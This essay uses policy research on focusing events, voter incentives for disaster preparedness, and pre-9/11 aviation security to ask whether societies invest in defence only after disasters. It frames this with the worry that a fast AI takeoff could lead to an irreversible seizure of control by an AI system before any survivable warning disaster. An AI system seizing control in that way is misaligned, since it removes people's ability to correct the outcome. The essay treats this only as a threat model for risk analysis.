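# Why defensive investment usually follows disasters, and what a fast AI takeoff would change

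## What a focusing event is

The United States Congress had failed for fourteen years to agree on an oil spill law when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska in March 1989. Seventeen months later, the president signed one. Policy scientists call such a disaster a focusing event. It is sudden, rare and harmful, the public and officials learn of it at about the same time, and it moves a problem up the political agenda, the short list of matters a government is actually dealing with. Defensive investment, or hardening, is money, rules or work that make a system harder to damage or quicker to recover. Much of it seems to have a similar history. Somebody proposes a protection, sometimes for decades, and little happens until something goes badly wrong, and then the old proposal passes quickly.

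Some people who study risks from AI worry that AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it so quickly that no disaster small enough to learn from would come first. How worrying this is depends partly on how closely defensive investment is tied to disasters.

### Three streams and a window

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). For the book, he interviewed people working on US health and transport policy to learn why governments take up some issues and not others. He started from the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently and come together in ways nobody planned. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) traces Kingdon's framework to this model and reports a long-standing complaint that the framework is too flexible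 to test easily.

Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that people in government think require action. The policy stream contains the proposals that analysts, officials, academics and lobbyists develop. The politics stream consists of the balance of parties, pressure from organised interests, and politicians' sense of the national mood. The streams develop largely independently. A change can pass during a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood coincide. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention may shift to a different problem before anyone has solved the first, and that most windows close unused.

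Old proposals do well after a disaster because public attention is so brief. Working out what is technically feasible, what it costs and who will oppose it can take years, while the attention may last only months, so anyone who starts drafting on the day of the disaster will probably finish too late. The people who succeed are those Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, who already have a solution and are waiting for a problem to attach it to. They "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", a line that Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes as advice to campaigners.

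The Alaskan spill fit this pattern closely. In 1986 the marine biologist Rick Steiner pressed Alaska to set up a citizens' advisory council like one he had seen overseeing the oil trade in Scotland, but the oil industry rejected the idea. After the spill, according to Hakai Magazine's *30 Years of OPA90*, legislators ordered two such councils. There had also been a dispute for years over double hulls, which put a second layer between a tanker's cargo and the rocks. The industry maintained that they did not prevent spills. Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* cites a Coast Guard estimate that a double hull would have cut the *Exxon Valdez* spill by up to 60 per cent.

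After a disaster, legislators can also adopt an existing proposal that doesn't fit the disaster especially well. The political scientist Birkland (2019) gives the example of the USA Patriot Act in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*. Congress passed the act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, long before the official commission had worked out what went wrong, and many if not most of its provisions had been on the American right's wish list for years.

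### From Kingdon's definition to Birkland's

Kingdon thought problems often need a push before people in government notice them. He used "focusing event" loosely for that push, which could be a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine.

Birkland, who did much to make the idea measurable, thinks this groups different things together. A disaster happens at a particular time and place, whereas activists and politicians promote symbols constantly, and a senator's experience of illness may influence a bill at any point in a career. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) therefore proposed a narrower definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out clause by clause. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare.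 People can reasonably see it as harmful or as a sign of possible future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

The definition includes concentration because people respond more to concentrated harm. Kingdon pointed out that an air crash kills many people at once while car accidents kill a few at a time in many places, and aviation gets the focusing events although flying is safer. Rarity matters because a field that has a disaster every month may stop reacting to them. Simultaneous discovery matters because officials or an industry that learn of a problem well before everyone else have time to prepare a response or play the problem down. They don't have that time when a tanker hits a reef and is on the evening news.

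Birkland calls events that meet these conditions *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell on the day how much an event will focus attention. Researchers can find out only by watching the agenda afterwards, and Birkland has argued that two years is long enough to see the effect. He calls the theory "retrodictive", meaning that it explains events after they have happened.

This risks circularity. If researchers apply the term only to events that moved the agenda, then "focusing events move agendas" is true by definition, and no neglected disaster could count against it. Researchers can avoid this by choosing events by features visible at the time, such as deaths, damage and the number of people who might have been affected, and then counting how many led to anything. Birkland's 1997 definition allows this but doesn't require it, and he concedes that scholars tend to study fields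 prone to disaster, so they may be choosing their cases partly by the outcome they want to explain.

By 2019 he had also changed his mind about what a disaster does. He had earlier supposed that it supplies information, because people investigate it and narrow the range of plausible causes and remedies. He now calls that account "at best incomplete". Where accidents recur, experts may learn almost nothing from one more, and more information doesn't necessarily make a problem less ambiguous. A disaster first prompts a rush of competing explanations. After the shooting at Columbine High School in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parents and a shortage of money for prevention. Congress settled on harsher penalties and more funding for school security, which it had the constitutional power and the votes to pass. The range of options then shrinks as the drawbacks of acting become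 clearer. Delay helps defenders of the status quo, who only need to block action until the pressure to do something eases.

Birkland's revised position is that focusing events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but "do not by themselves create new politics and policies". This seems to me a correct reading of Kingdon, who had already written that such events need something else to accompany them.

 

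DeLeo and colleagues, citing work by the policy researcher O'Donovan, add the qualification that policy windows tend to open after repeated experience of the same failure rather than after a one-off event.

### Three events against the definition

The *Exxon Valdez* spill fits every part of the definition. Shortly after midnight on 24 March 1989, the ship struck Bligh Reef, which tore open eight of its eleven cargo tanks and spilled about 10.8 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Tankers had previously made the passage safely more than 8,700 times. Birkland thinks the spill shocked people far more than the same spill in an industrial harbour would have, because within hours television showed oiled birds in a supposedly pristine wilderness. He doubts it would have had the same effect twenty years earlier, when broadcasters could not have sent out the pictures so fast.

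The old stalemate in Congress "seemed to disappear overnight", according to *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article in *Natural Resources and Environment*. Both chambers had passed a version of the bill by November 1989, according to *1990*, a short history by Alyeska Pipeline, the company that runs the Alaskan pipeline. They took another nine months to reconcile the two versions. The House's final vote, on 3 August 1990, was 360 to 0, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 101st Congress > House > Vote 671*.

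The speed is easy to overstate, though, because the response lag, the time from a disaster to a protective measure in force, depends on what one counts as the measure. The lag was seventeen months for the law but about three decades for the hulls themselves. The National Academies, assessing the Act, expected nearly all the world's oil tankers to have double hulls only by about 2020.

Three Mile Island is a harder case. In 1979 a reactor at this Pennsylvania power station lost coolant and part of its fuel melted. The accident was sudden and rare, and it happened in one place, but it did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed no one. Birkland, relying on the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones, says that the closed circle of officials and legislators who had promoted nuclear power had lost control of the subject by 1974. On that account, the accident hastened a decline in the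 American nuclear industry that was already well under way, though many people believe it finished the industry off.

After the Alaskan spill, oil companies kept away from congressional hearings, and when they did appear they talked about oil spills in general. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies came to Congress readily and argued that the accident was a success because the backup systems had held. Birkland's explanation is that the damage from Three Mile Island was open to interpretation and the politics of nuclear power had already polarised. Both factors are plausible, but the two accidents differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which mattered more.

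DeLeo and colleagues compared COVID-19 with each part of the definition and found that it fails most of them. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden like an earthquake. Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and the United States confirmed its first case three weeks later. The pandemic also struck the whole world rather than a particular area, and American health officials knew of the danger before most of the public did.

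Yet COVID-19 dominated the agenda as thoroughly as any disaster on record. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* for each quarter from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020, and compared them with case numbers. They report that each additional 1.7 million COVID-19 cases (one standard deviation) went with almost 70 per cent more entries in the *Congressional Record*. Their model probably implies a larger increase, roughly a doubling, because they seem to have read its coefficient of 0.706 directly as a percentage, and models of this type usually have a logarithmic link.

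Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, one of them worth $2 trillion. The laws funded relief, testing, treatment and loans, but none was designed to change institutions to prevent the next pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues wrote during the crisis and expected reforms to follow, so their assessment is an early one. Still, it shows that enormous spending after a disaster need not be defensive investment, and that a long emergency can use up the attention that prevention would need.

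They conclude that sudden events and slowly accumulating evidence lie on a continuum, and that evidence that accumulates fast enough works much like a shock. If so, Birkland's clauses are better at describing a typical focusing event than at defining what counts as one.

### Warnings, indicators and near misses

A focusing event is different from a warning or an indicator. A warning is information, given before any harm occurs, that a particular kind of harm may come. Riki Ott, who spoke for fishermen in Cordova, Alaska, told a House committee in May 1989 that she had warned her community of a very high chance of a spill; the Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990) printed her testimony in its report. An indicator is a statistic that tracks a problem, such as a crime rate or a count of infections. In Kingdon's account, indicators can also open a policy window, but often not on their own.

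A near miss is an event that could have caused a disaster but did not, because of luck or a last safeguard. Birkland's definition of a focusing event can include near misses, because it covers events that only reveal the possibility of future harm. Requiring actual harm would separate the two more clearly. The distinction is useful because nuclear companies could present Three Mile Island as proof that the safeguards worked, while nobody could have made that argument about an oil spill that coated a thousand miles of coast. Near misses may still prompt large defensive efforts, but that is a separate empirical question.

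Writers on AI also use "warning shot" for an incident short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger is real. A warning shot may do serious harm and so also be a focusing event, or it may be a near miss that hurts nobody.

### Three claims about disasters and defence

People who say that societies only act after a disaster may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

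Hardly anyone disputes the attention claim, which is that disasters raise attention to the problems they expose. Birkland himself calls it unsurprising and thinks the interesting question is how much attention a given event gets.

The clustering claim is that large defensive investments bunch together after disasters. American environmental law has several examples. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990* groups the Alaskan spill with the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal, which led to the Superfund clean-up law, and the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, which led to an American law on emergency planning. But anyone who starts from famous laws and looks for their causes will find disasters, and will miss the disasters that led to no law, as well as any laws passed without one. A proper test starts from the disasters, as researchers have done across countries.

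The necessity claim, that no large defensive investment comes without a disaster first, is much stronger, and the Alaskan case counts against a simple version of it. The state, the industry and the Coast Guard had agreed on traffic lanes, limits on sailing in high winds and a rule that ships slow down for ice by the time tankers began to leave Valdez in 1977, before any disaster in the Sound. Walter Parker, who later chaired the Alaska Oil Spill Commission, had run a full-scale simulation of the port to find out what would put a ship on the rocks. The rules worked for about two years. Then the oil industry went to court and stopped the state from enforcing them, shippers stopped following them, and the Coast Guard let it happen. The commission concluded that keeping to the original rules would have prevented the 1989 wreck. Alaska mainly lacked the will to maintain its protections through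 years in which nothing went wrong.

Influenza is another exception. In the 2000s, a strain of bird flu spread slowly enough for American policymakers to revise vaccine liability rules and how agencies would handle an emergency, and the pandemic they feared from that strain never came.

A defender of the necessity claim could reply that it concerns large investments, and that these measures were modest next to rebuilding the world's tanker fleet. That is fair, as long as the defender defines "large" before looking at the cases. The defender could also reply that disasters elsewhere, such as the 1967 wreck of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* off England, had helped make the measures possible. This reply is riskier because some disaster precedes almost any safety measure. If any earlier disaster counts, the claim can't be wrong and has little content.

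The worry about AI depends on the necessity claim, or something close to it. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or less. A decisive event is one after which people can no longer correct the outcome, such as an irreversible seizure of control by an AI system. A survivable disaster leaves a society able to learn from it and build defences. The *Exxon Valdez* spill was survivable in this sense, although 40 million gallons of oil were still aboard and the ship was in danger of capsizing. The worry is that a fast takeoff might lead to a decisive event with no survivable disaster before it, and that societies that wait for a disaster before investing in defence would then act too late.

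## Why warnings alone rarely release the money

In January 2005, experts described the old levees of California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb". No large repair programme had followed by that August, when Hurricane Katrina broke the levees in New Orleans. In November 2006, Californians voted to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, $3 billion of it for the Central Valley. The measure, Proposition 1E, won 64 per cent of the vote statewide and 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not protect. Katrina had presumably taught engineers little new about California's levees.

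Healy and Malhotra (2009) tell this story in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* to illustrate a general claim that voters reward politicians for helping after a disaster but not for preparing before one. Other researchers blame limited attention in government or the number of warnings, and there is also a case that waiting is sometimes sensible. These accounts are compatible, but they call for different remedies. For instance, a clearer warning might help a distracted official, but not one who expects to lose votes by acting on it.

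### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra collected presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 for nearly all of the 3,141 counties in the United States, along with federal disaster spending in each county over the three years before each election. They separated relief, which is money that arrives after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who have lost crops, from preparedness. Preparedness is a kind of defensive investment that includes flood control works, planning for earthquakes and hurricanes, and firefighter training. They then estimated how a county's vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending, controlling for the damage the county had suffered and its vote in the previous election. This method compares each county with itself over time and removes the effect of anything that shifted the vote nationwide in a given election, such as a recession.

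When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. In a separate national calculation, 1 per cent more relief cost about $122 million and gained about 4,500 votes, or roughly $27,000 for each extra vote. For preparedness spending, the estimated effect on the vote was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

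Preparedness projects won no votes even when they began and ended within a single presidential term, so the reason is probably not that voters credit the wrong president for projects, such as levees, that can take longer than a presidency to build. Big projects did no better than small ones. Among relief spending, only payments to individuals won votes, while relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, won no more than preparedness did. Voters may therefore be rewarding cheques rather than relief as such. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward that as well.

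Federal spending was consistent with these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Malhotra later used the same finding at Good Authority, a political science site, to explain why the United States was poorly equipped for a pandemic.

The imbalance would matter little if preparedness didn't work, so Healy and Malhotra also estimated its value. They found that 1 per cent more preparedness spending in a county over two election cycles was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage in the next one. Damage across the country averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so that reduction comes to about $49.4 million. One per cent of preparedness spending was about $6.7 million, which gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar within one cycle. Levees keep working after that, so the estimate also counts later cycles, discounted by 4 per cent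 a year for the return the money could have earned elsewhere and by another 6 per cent for wear on the levees. Each four-year cycle is then worth about two-thirds as much as the one before. Discounting also reduces the first cycle's $7.37 to about $5, and the sum over all cycles is about $15 for each dollar spent.

The standard error on the 0.105 implies a wide 95 per cent range for this figure, very roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that governments probably build the most urgent projects first, so an additional dollar would do less good than those already spent. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* cites expert estimates of $4 to $15, and even $4 would be an excellent return.

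Healy and Malhotra studied how people voted and had no data on opinions, so their result doesn't show what people want. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey that put the question directly to 2,932 American adults. Asked to choose a priority, 69 per cent chose preventing disasters and 20 per cent chose relieving them. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Respondents then rated hypothetical governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters. Spending more on prevention raised a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief did.

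Survey answers may not match how people vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for real votes. They found eleven referendums between 1990 and 2022 that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections and that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved nine of the eleven, or 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of such referendums on all subjects. One more defeat would have put the approval rate slightly below that average. Some of the votes also came just after a disaster. The only measure for which they could find an earlier statewide poll was Proposition 1E, which Healy and Malhotra cite to show that Californians needed Katrina before they would repair their levees.

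The survey has another weakness as evidence about warnings. Respondents read that prevention is when government "spends ahead to prevent a future disaster". This implies that a disaster is coming and that the money will stop it, and an official who receives a warning rarely knows either. Most people would pay to stop a flood they were sure of, but the survey probably provides little evidence of how they would treat an engineer's estimate that a levee has a one in fifty chance of failing this year.

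Still, voters may want preparedness but not reward it because they never hear about it, whereas relief follows an event that is already on the news. Some evidence supports this. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency, FEMA, ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote share changed by 1.9 per cent more in the Democrats' favour in those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra, who report this result, warn that the communities may have differed from other places in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage it had reportedly helped to limit.

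Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, put more of the blame on politicians. In their surveys, the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but state legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. In Gilens and colleagues' account of the study, people who learned what their state spent wanted it to spend about six times as much on both. A legislator could reasonably discount that answer, because it doesn't show which of the two people would put first.

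Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. People who had suffered in a disaster, who might be expected to press hardest for protection, gave no more to preparedness than anyone else. This held whether the researchers used people's own accounts or the recorded damage and injuries in their counties. The result is only a correlation, and it compares people by personal experience. Nearly everyone in the sample had presumably seen Katrina on television, so the study can't show whether a focusing event shifts opinion across a whole country at once. But it does make it less likely that victims drive the change that follows a disaster.

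Bechtel and Mannino also ran an experiment in which information did make a difference. People who received no extra information gave preparedness about $44 million on average. Others, chosen at random, read that more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, and they gave about $5 million more. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally. The increase was modest for such a dramatic claim. Anderson and colleagues similarly found that information about past losses could raise support without any forecast of future ones. Both studies suggest that a past disaster makes a good argument for preparing, but neither gives much reason to think that a forecast of a new kind of disaster would do as well.

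Voters might reject spending that would benefit them even when they understand the situation perfectly well. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a formal model in which politicians know their own motives but voters do not. For example, a governor who proposes an expensive levee may have good engineering advice or friends in the construction business, and voters who see only the bill can't tell which. In the model's equilibrium (where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour), voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more. A disaster could plausibly ease this problem, because once a levee has failed on television, an honest governor has a reason to spend that everyone can check.

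Gilens and colleagues offer some evidence against this. Their respondents did not find the danger of corruption an especially good reason to favour relief over prevention. But they knew exactly what the hypothetical governor had spent the money on, so they had little reason for the suspicion the model depends on. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties, and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. Under roughly these conditions, a voter could rule out bad motives, but an expert warning alone doesn't meet them.

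The electoral explanation therefore seems to hold, but in a weaker form than Healy and Malhotra gave it. Voters will often support preparedness when they face the choice directly, which happens after disasters but seldom in ordinary elections.

### Attention that comes late and all at once

Officials also have to notice a problem before they can act on it. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) start from the observation that governments have more information than they can attend to, since interest groups, think tanks and agencies all have reasons to supply it.

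Officials tend to fix on one or two indicators of a problem. With unlimited attention, they would combine every indicator into one index, giving more weight to the relevant and reliable ones, and adjust policy in proportion whenever the index moved. Instead, policy drifts away from what the neglected indicators would justify, and the error grows until nobody can ignore it. Officials then correct it all at once and often go too far. Jones and Baumgartner call this disproportionate information processing. They mention the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where American policymakers treated plentiful information about problems as irrelevant until photographs of abused prisoners appeared.

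In lecture slides, Baumgartner writes the idea as a rule. Let S be the strength of the current signal, R the government's response, and C a threshold. If the sum of S and the earlier signals exceeds C, then R = βS. Otherwise R = λS, where λ is much smaller than β.

Warnings add up in this model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold for a response is 10 and every year brings a warning of strength 3. The government barely reacts for three years, then responds in the fourth, when the total reaches 12, although the fourth warning was no stronger than the first. A disaster of strength 11 would have crossed the threshold immediately. A disaster is therefore the fastest way to get a response, but a series of warnings can also produce one if somebody keeps track of them. This fits DeLeo and colleagues' suggestion that evidence which accumulates fast enough works much like a shock.

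Institutions raise the threshold. A small change may pass because its opponents don't bother to fight it, whereas a larger one gives them a reason to use every committee and veto available. But if the signal becomes strong enough, some opponents give up or start supporting the change, which may end up larger than the signal justified.

Jones and Baumgartner support this with the distribution of yearly budget changes. If governments adjusted spending in proportion to many separate indicators, those changes should follow a bell curve. This follows from the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many independent influences of comparable size tends towards a bell curve, even if the individual influences have quite different distributions. Jones and Baumgartner simulated five oddly shaped indicators with 10,000 random values each and calculated the kurtosis of the total, a measure of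 how much of the variation comes from extreme values. With equal weights, kurtosis was 2.94, against 3 for a true bell curve. When they gave one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each, to imitate an official who fixes on a single indicator, it rose to 5.65.

Real budgets follow the same pattern as the lopsided simulation, but more strongly. Most changes in American federal programme budgets between 1947 and 2003 were close to modest growth, but there were many more huge jumps than a bell curve would predict. Baumgartner gives a kurtosis of 40 for domestic spending and 66 for defence over a much longer period, and shows that daily movements of the Dow Jones share index are much closer to a bell curve than changes in federal spending are. Researchers have found similar shapes in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and Texas school districts.

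The pattern is real, but it doesn't prove that governments ignore warnings. Jones and Baumgartner pooled budget changes from many programmes because no single programme has a long enough history. If some programmes are calm and others volatile, the pooled changes will have a high peak and long tails even when each programme's changes follow a bell curve. The central limit theorem is also less helpful for a single hazard, because spending on flood control ought to depend mainly on floods, which cause small losses in many years and terrible losses in a few. A government that responded in perfect proportion to those losses would still have a lumpy flood-control budget.

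Researchers also debate the exact shape of the distribution of budget changes. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues argued in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) that budget changes in many democracies follow a power law, in which changes become rarer by a fixed factor each time their size doubles. *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead*, a summary of a 2020 paper by Matthias Fatke, Christian Breunig and Jones himself, urges caution about the usual test for such laws. The debate matters little for warnings, because the distribution has a long tail of large changes either way.

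Better evidence of limited attention may come from cases where one disaster draws money away from defences against others. In the three years before the 2000 election, the federal government spent $1.59 a person preparing for natural disasters, compared with $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift of priorities towards terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. There was no new evidence that hurricanes had become less dangerous, and Katrina struck in 2005.

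Most disasters don't seem to draw this kind of attention. In the county data, more damage led to more relief but had no detectable effect on preparedness, and Healy and Malhotra infer that only very conspicuous events like Katrina can change this. However, their method removes any change that affected the whole country at once, so it would miss a nationwide response, and the finding is about local spending after local disasters.

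### Too many warnings

Officials have limited attention, and they also struggle to tell which warnings deserve it. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined this difficulty in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), her study of the Japanese attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. Borrowing terms from communications engineering, she called evidence that points to a particular danger a "signal" and the mass of irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it "noise". American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and senior officials expected war, but evidence also pointed to the Philippines, Thailand, Borneo and even the Soviet Union as possible targets. After the attack, investigators could easily pick out the signals about Hawaii because they knew what to look for.

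Acting on a warning can also do harm, for example when people misread it. On 27 November 1941, Washington warned the commanders in Hawaii that war might be close. The army commander there thought sabotage was the most likely danger, so he parked his aircraft close together where guards could watch them, which made them much easier to bomb.

When a danger is rare, false alarms can quickly outnumber true ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a danger is real in one year out of a hundred. Analysts spot it nine times out of ten when it is real, and they raise a false alarm in one out of ten of the other years. Over a thousand years they would give about 9 true warnings and 99 false ones, so only one warning in twelve would be right. An official who ignored every warning would be right eleven times out of twelve, but would be disgraced when a warning proved true. Responding every time is worthwhile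 if a response costs less than a twelfth of the loss it would prevent. Putting a harbour on alert for a few days may meet that condition, but evacuating a city may well not.

Anyone judging past officials also needs to know about the false alarms, such as the bird flu pandemic feared in the 2000s. A historian who collects only the warnings that came true will find negligence everywhere. This problem also applies to the ignored aviation warnings before September 2001.

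Wohlstetter's account seems to me to fit surprise attacks much better than it fits levees.

 

Noise among warnings is a fair excuse for not knowing the day of an attack, but a poor one for leaving a known weakness alone for years. Officials don't have to pick out the true warning to build a defence against a whole class of dangers, because a sound levee holds back whichever flood arrives. In the Central Valley, the experts broadly agreed about the danger, and there were no rival warnings to confuse anyone. The long American argument over double hulls was about whether they worked, not about which tanker would hit a reef.

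### When waiting makes sense

Even a far-sighted, attentive government might refuse to pay before a disaster and agree to pay afterwards, because the disaster is evidence about the risk.

Suppose that a new kind of disaster would cost $1 billion, and that its yearly risk is either 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the higher figure is right. The expected risk is 10 per cent of 5 per cent plus 90 per cent of 0.1 per cent, or 0.59 per cent a year. A defence that would prevent the entire loss costs $10 million a year, so it breaks even at a yearly risk of 1 per cent. At 0.59 per cent it saves only $5.9 million a year on average, so a government that cares about average costs should turn it down.

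If the disaster then happens, the odds in favour of the higher figure rise from 1:9 to 50:9, a probability of about 85 per cent, because a disaster is fifty times as likely if the risk is 5 per cent as it is if the risk is 0.1 per cent. The expected risk rises to about 4.3 per cent, and the defence easily passes. A quiet year lowers the odds on the higher figure by only about 5 per cent, because quiet years are common whichever figure is right.

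| What has happened | Belief that the risk is 5% | Expected yearly risk | Average yearly saving from the $10 million defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 0.59% | $5.9 million |
| Ten quiet years | 6.3% | 0.41% | $4.1 million |
| One disaster | 85% | 4.3% | $43 million |
| One disaster, then ten quiet years | 77% | 3.9% | $39 million |

This does excuse some decisions that look terrible in hindsight. The government was right, on the evidence it had, to reject the defence. It thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the risk was the lower one, in which case the defence would cost ten times what it saved. After the disaster, it will still seem negligent when somebody finds the memo that recommended the defence.

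But it is only a partial excuse, because disasters aren't the only evidence. The defence breaks even once belief in the higher figure reaches about 18 per cent. A warning that is about twice as likely to appear if the danger is high as if it is low is enough to raise that belief from 10 per cent to 18. A careful engineering inspection could easily be that informative. A government that dismissed such a warning and waited for the disaster would be making a mistake by its own standards.

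It would also be wrong to wait without investigating. Finding out which figure is correct would be worth up to $4 million a year on average, because there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is 5 per cent, in which case the government would gain $40 million a year by building the defence. Cheaper measures may be worth their cost from the start. A plan that halves the loss for $1 million a year would save almost $3 million a year.

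The result also depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the disaster would cost $2 billion, the defence breaks even at a risk of 0.5 per cent and is worth having from the start. After five quiet years, though, the expected risk falls just below 0.5 per cent and, by the same reasoning, the defence is no longer worth keeping. This could be an innocent explanation for the lapse of Alaska's tanker rules, although the oil industry's wish to save money is a simpler one. Waiting for proof is also only an option if someone is still able to act on it after the disaster.

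Rational waiting is a weak explanation for delayed spending on familiar hazards. Americans have long records of floods and hurricanes, and if preparedness saves even $3 for each dollar spent, it was worth funding long before the latest disaster. The explanation works better for new dangers, because there is no record of them and a single event can change a reasonable person's mind.

In a reader's comment at Econlib (2008), David Balan guessed that prevention is politically rewarding after a disaster. He wrote that people might be updating their beliefs about the risk, but he thought it more likely that the disaster had simply made the danger salient. The invented example suggests a way to tell these explanations apart. A government that had learned from the disaster would keep valuing the defence for decades, since the original $10 million defence would fail the test again only after about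 64 quiet years. If the disaster had only drawn people's attention to the danger, their support should fade much sooner.

The limited evidence suggests that disasters release money by drawing attention to a risk, and that this attention fades. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named levees and hurricane protection as their top concern. The difference between the two questions exaggerates the fall, and some people may have relaxed because repairs were under way. Purchases of flood insurance also tend to rise after a flood and then drop back. The city's earlier history is stronger evidence. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a large project to strengthen the levees and planned to finish it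 in 1978. It moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Katrina hit.

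## Aviation security before and after 11 September 2001

The United States also built most of its airport defences in response to disasters. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, required them to run passenger checkpoints from 1973, after a spate of hijackings. It turned to finding bombs in luggage after one destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland in 1988. On 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners, flew three into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and killed almost 3,000 people. According to *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report, the FAA had historically acted decisively only after a disaster or the discovery of a specific plot.

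Before the attacks, officials, auditors and commissions had described most of the weaknesses that the hijackers used. Unusually full records make it possible to trace what happened to each warning.

### The record before the attacks

The United States had already survived a smaller attack that could have served as a warning. In February 1993 a truck bomb under the World Trade Center killed six people and injured more than a thousand. Ramzi Yousef, who planted it, later said he had hoped to kill 250,000. The FBI identified the van within days and arrested one of the plotters when he returned for his $400 rental deposit. The 9/11 Commission thinks this success did some harm, because it gave the impression that police and courts could cope with terrorism. Prosecutors had to prove the defendants' guilt, and no one in a trial is responsible for assessing whether a worse attack is coming. Nuclear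 companies had taken similar reassurance from the Three Mile Island accident.

In December 1994 Algerian militants hijacked an Air France airliner in Algiers, and French commandos stormed it at Marseille. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the hijackers most likely meant to blow up the plane over Paris but may have planned to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. Soon after, an accomplice of Ramzi Yousef told police in the Philippines that the two had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. American airline crews still trained for hijackers who wanted to negotiate.

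The largest security effort of the decade followed the explosion of TWA Flight 800 off Long Island in July 1996, which many people suspected was caused by a bomb. Eight days later, President Clinton announced a commission under Vice President Al Gore, which produced twenty security recommendations by 9 September. In October, Congress appropriated more than $400 million for bomb-detection equipment and other measures. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) calls this response unprecedented. Investigators later concluded that the cause was a fuel tank explosion, not a bomb.

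The Gore Commission's other ideas were less successful. Aviation Week's *Gore Commission Weighs In On User Funding, Backs Off On Baggage Matching* reported at the time that the commission had backed off requiring airlines to match every bag to a passenger. The commission also asked the FBI and CIA to supply names from their watchlists, but in September 2001 the FAA's no-fly list had 12 names, while a State Department list of known and suspected terrorists had about 60,000. FlightGlobal reports that almost all the recommendations took effect on international flights, but the hijackers of 2001 chose domestic ones.

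The commission also endorsed a 1996 law requiring the FAA to certify the companies that airlines hired to screen passengers. Auditors had complained about screening for years. *Aviation Security* (2000), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that screeners missed 13 per cent of test objects in 1978 and 20 per cent in 1987. The government kept later results secret, but detection rates continued to fall. Annual staff turnover averaged 126 per cent at 19 large airports. At one airport, screeners started at as little as $6.25 an hour, while a fast-food restaurant in the same building paid $7. The FAA had reported progress where there was none by running more easy tests and fewer hard ones.

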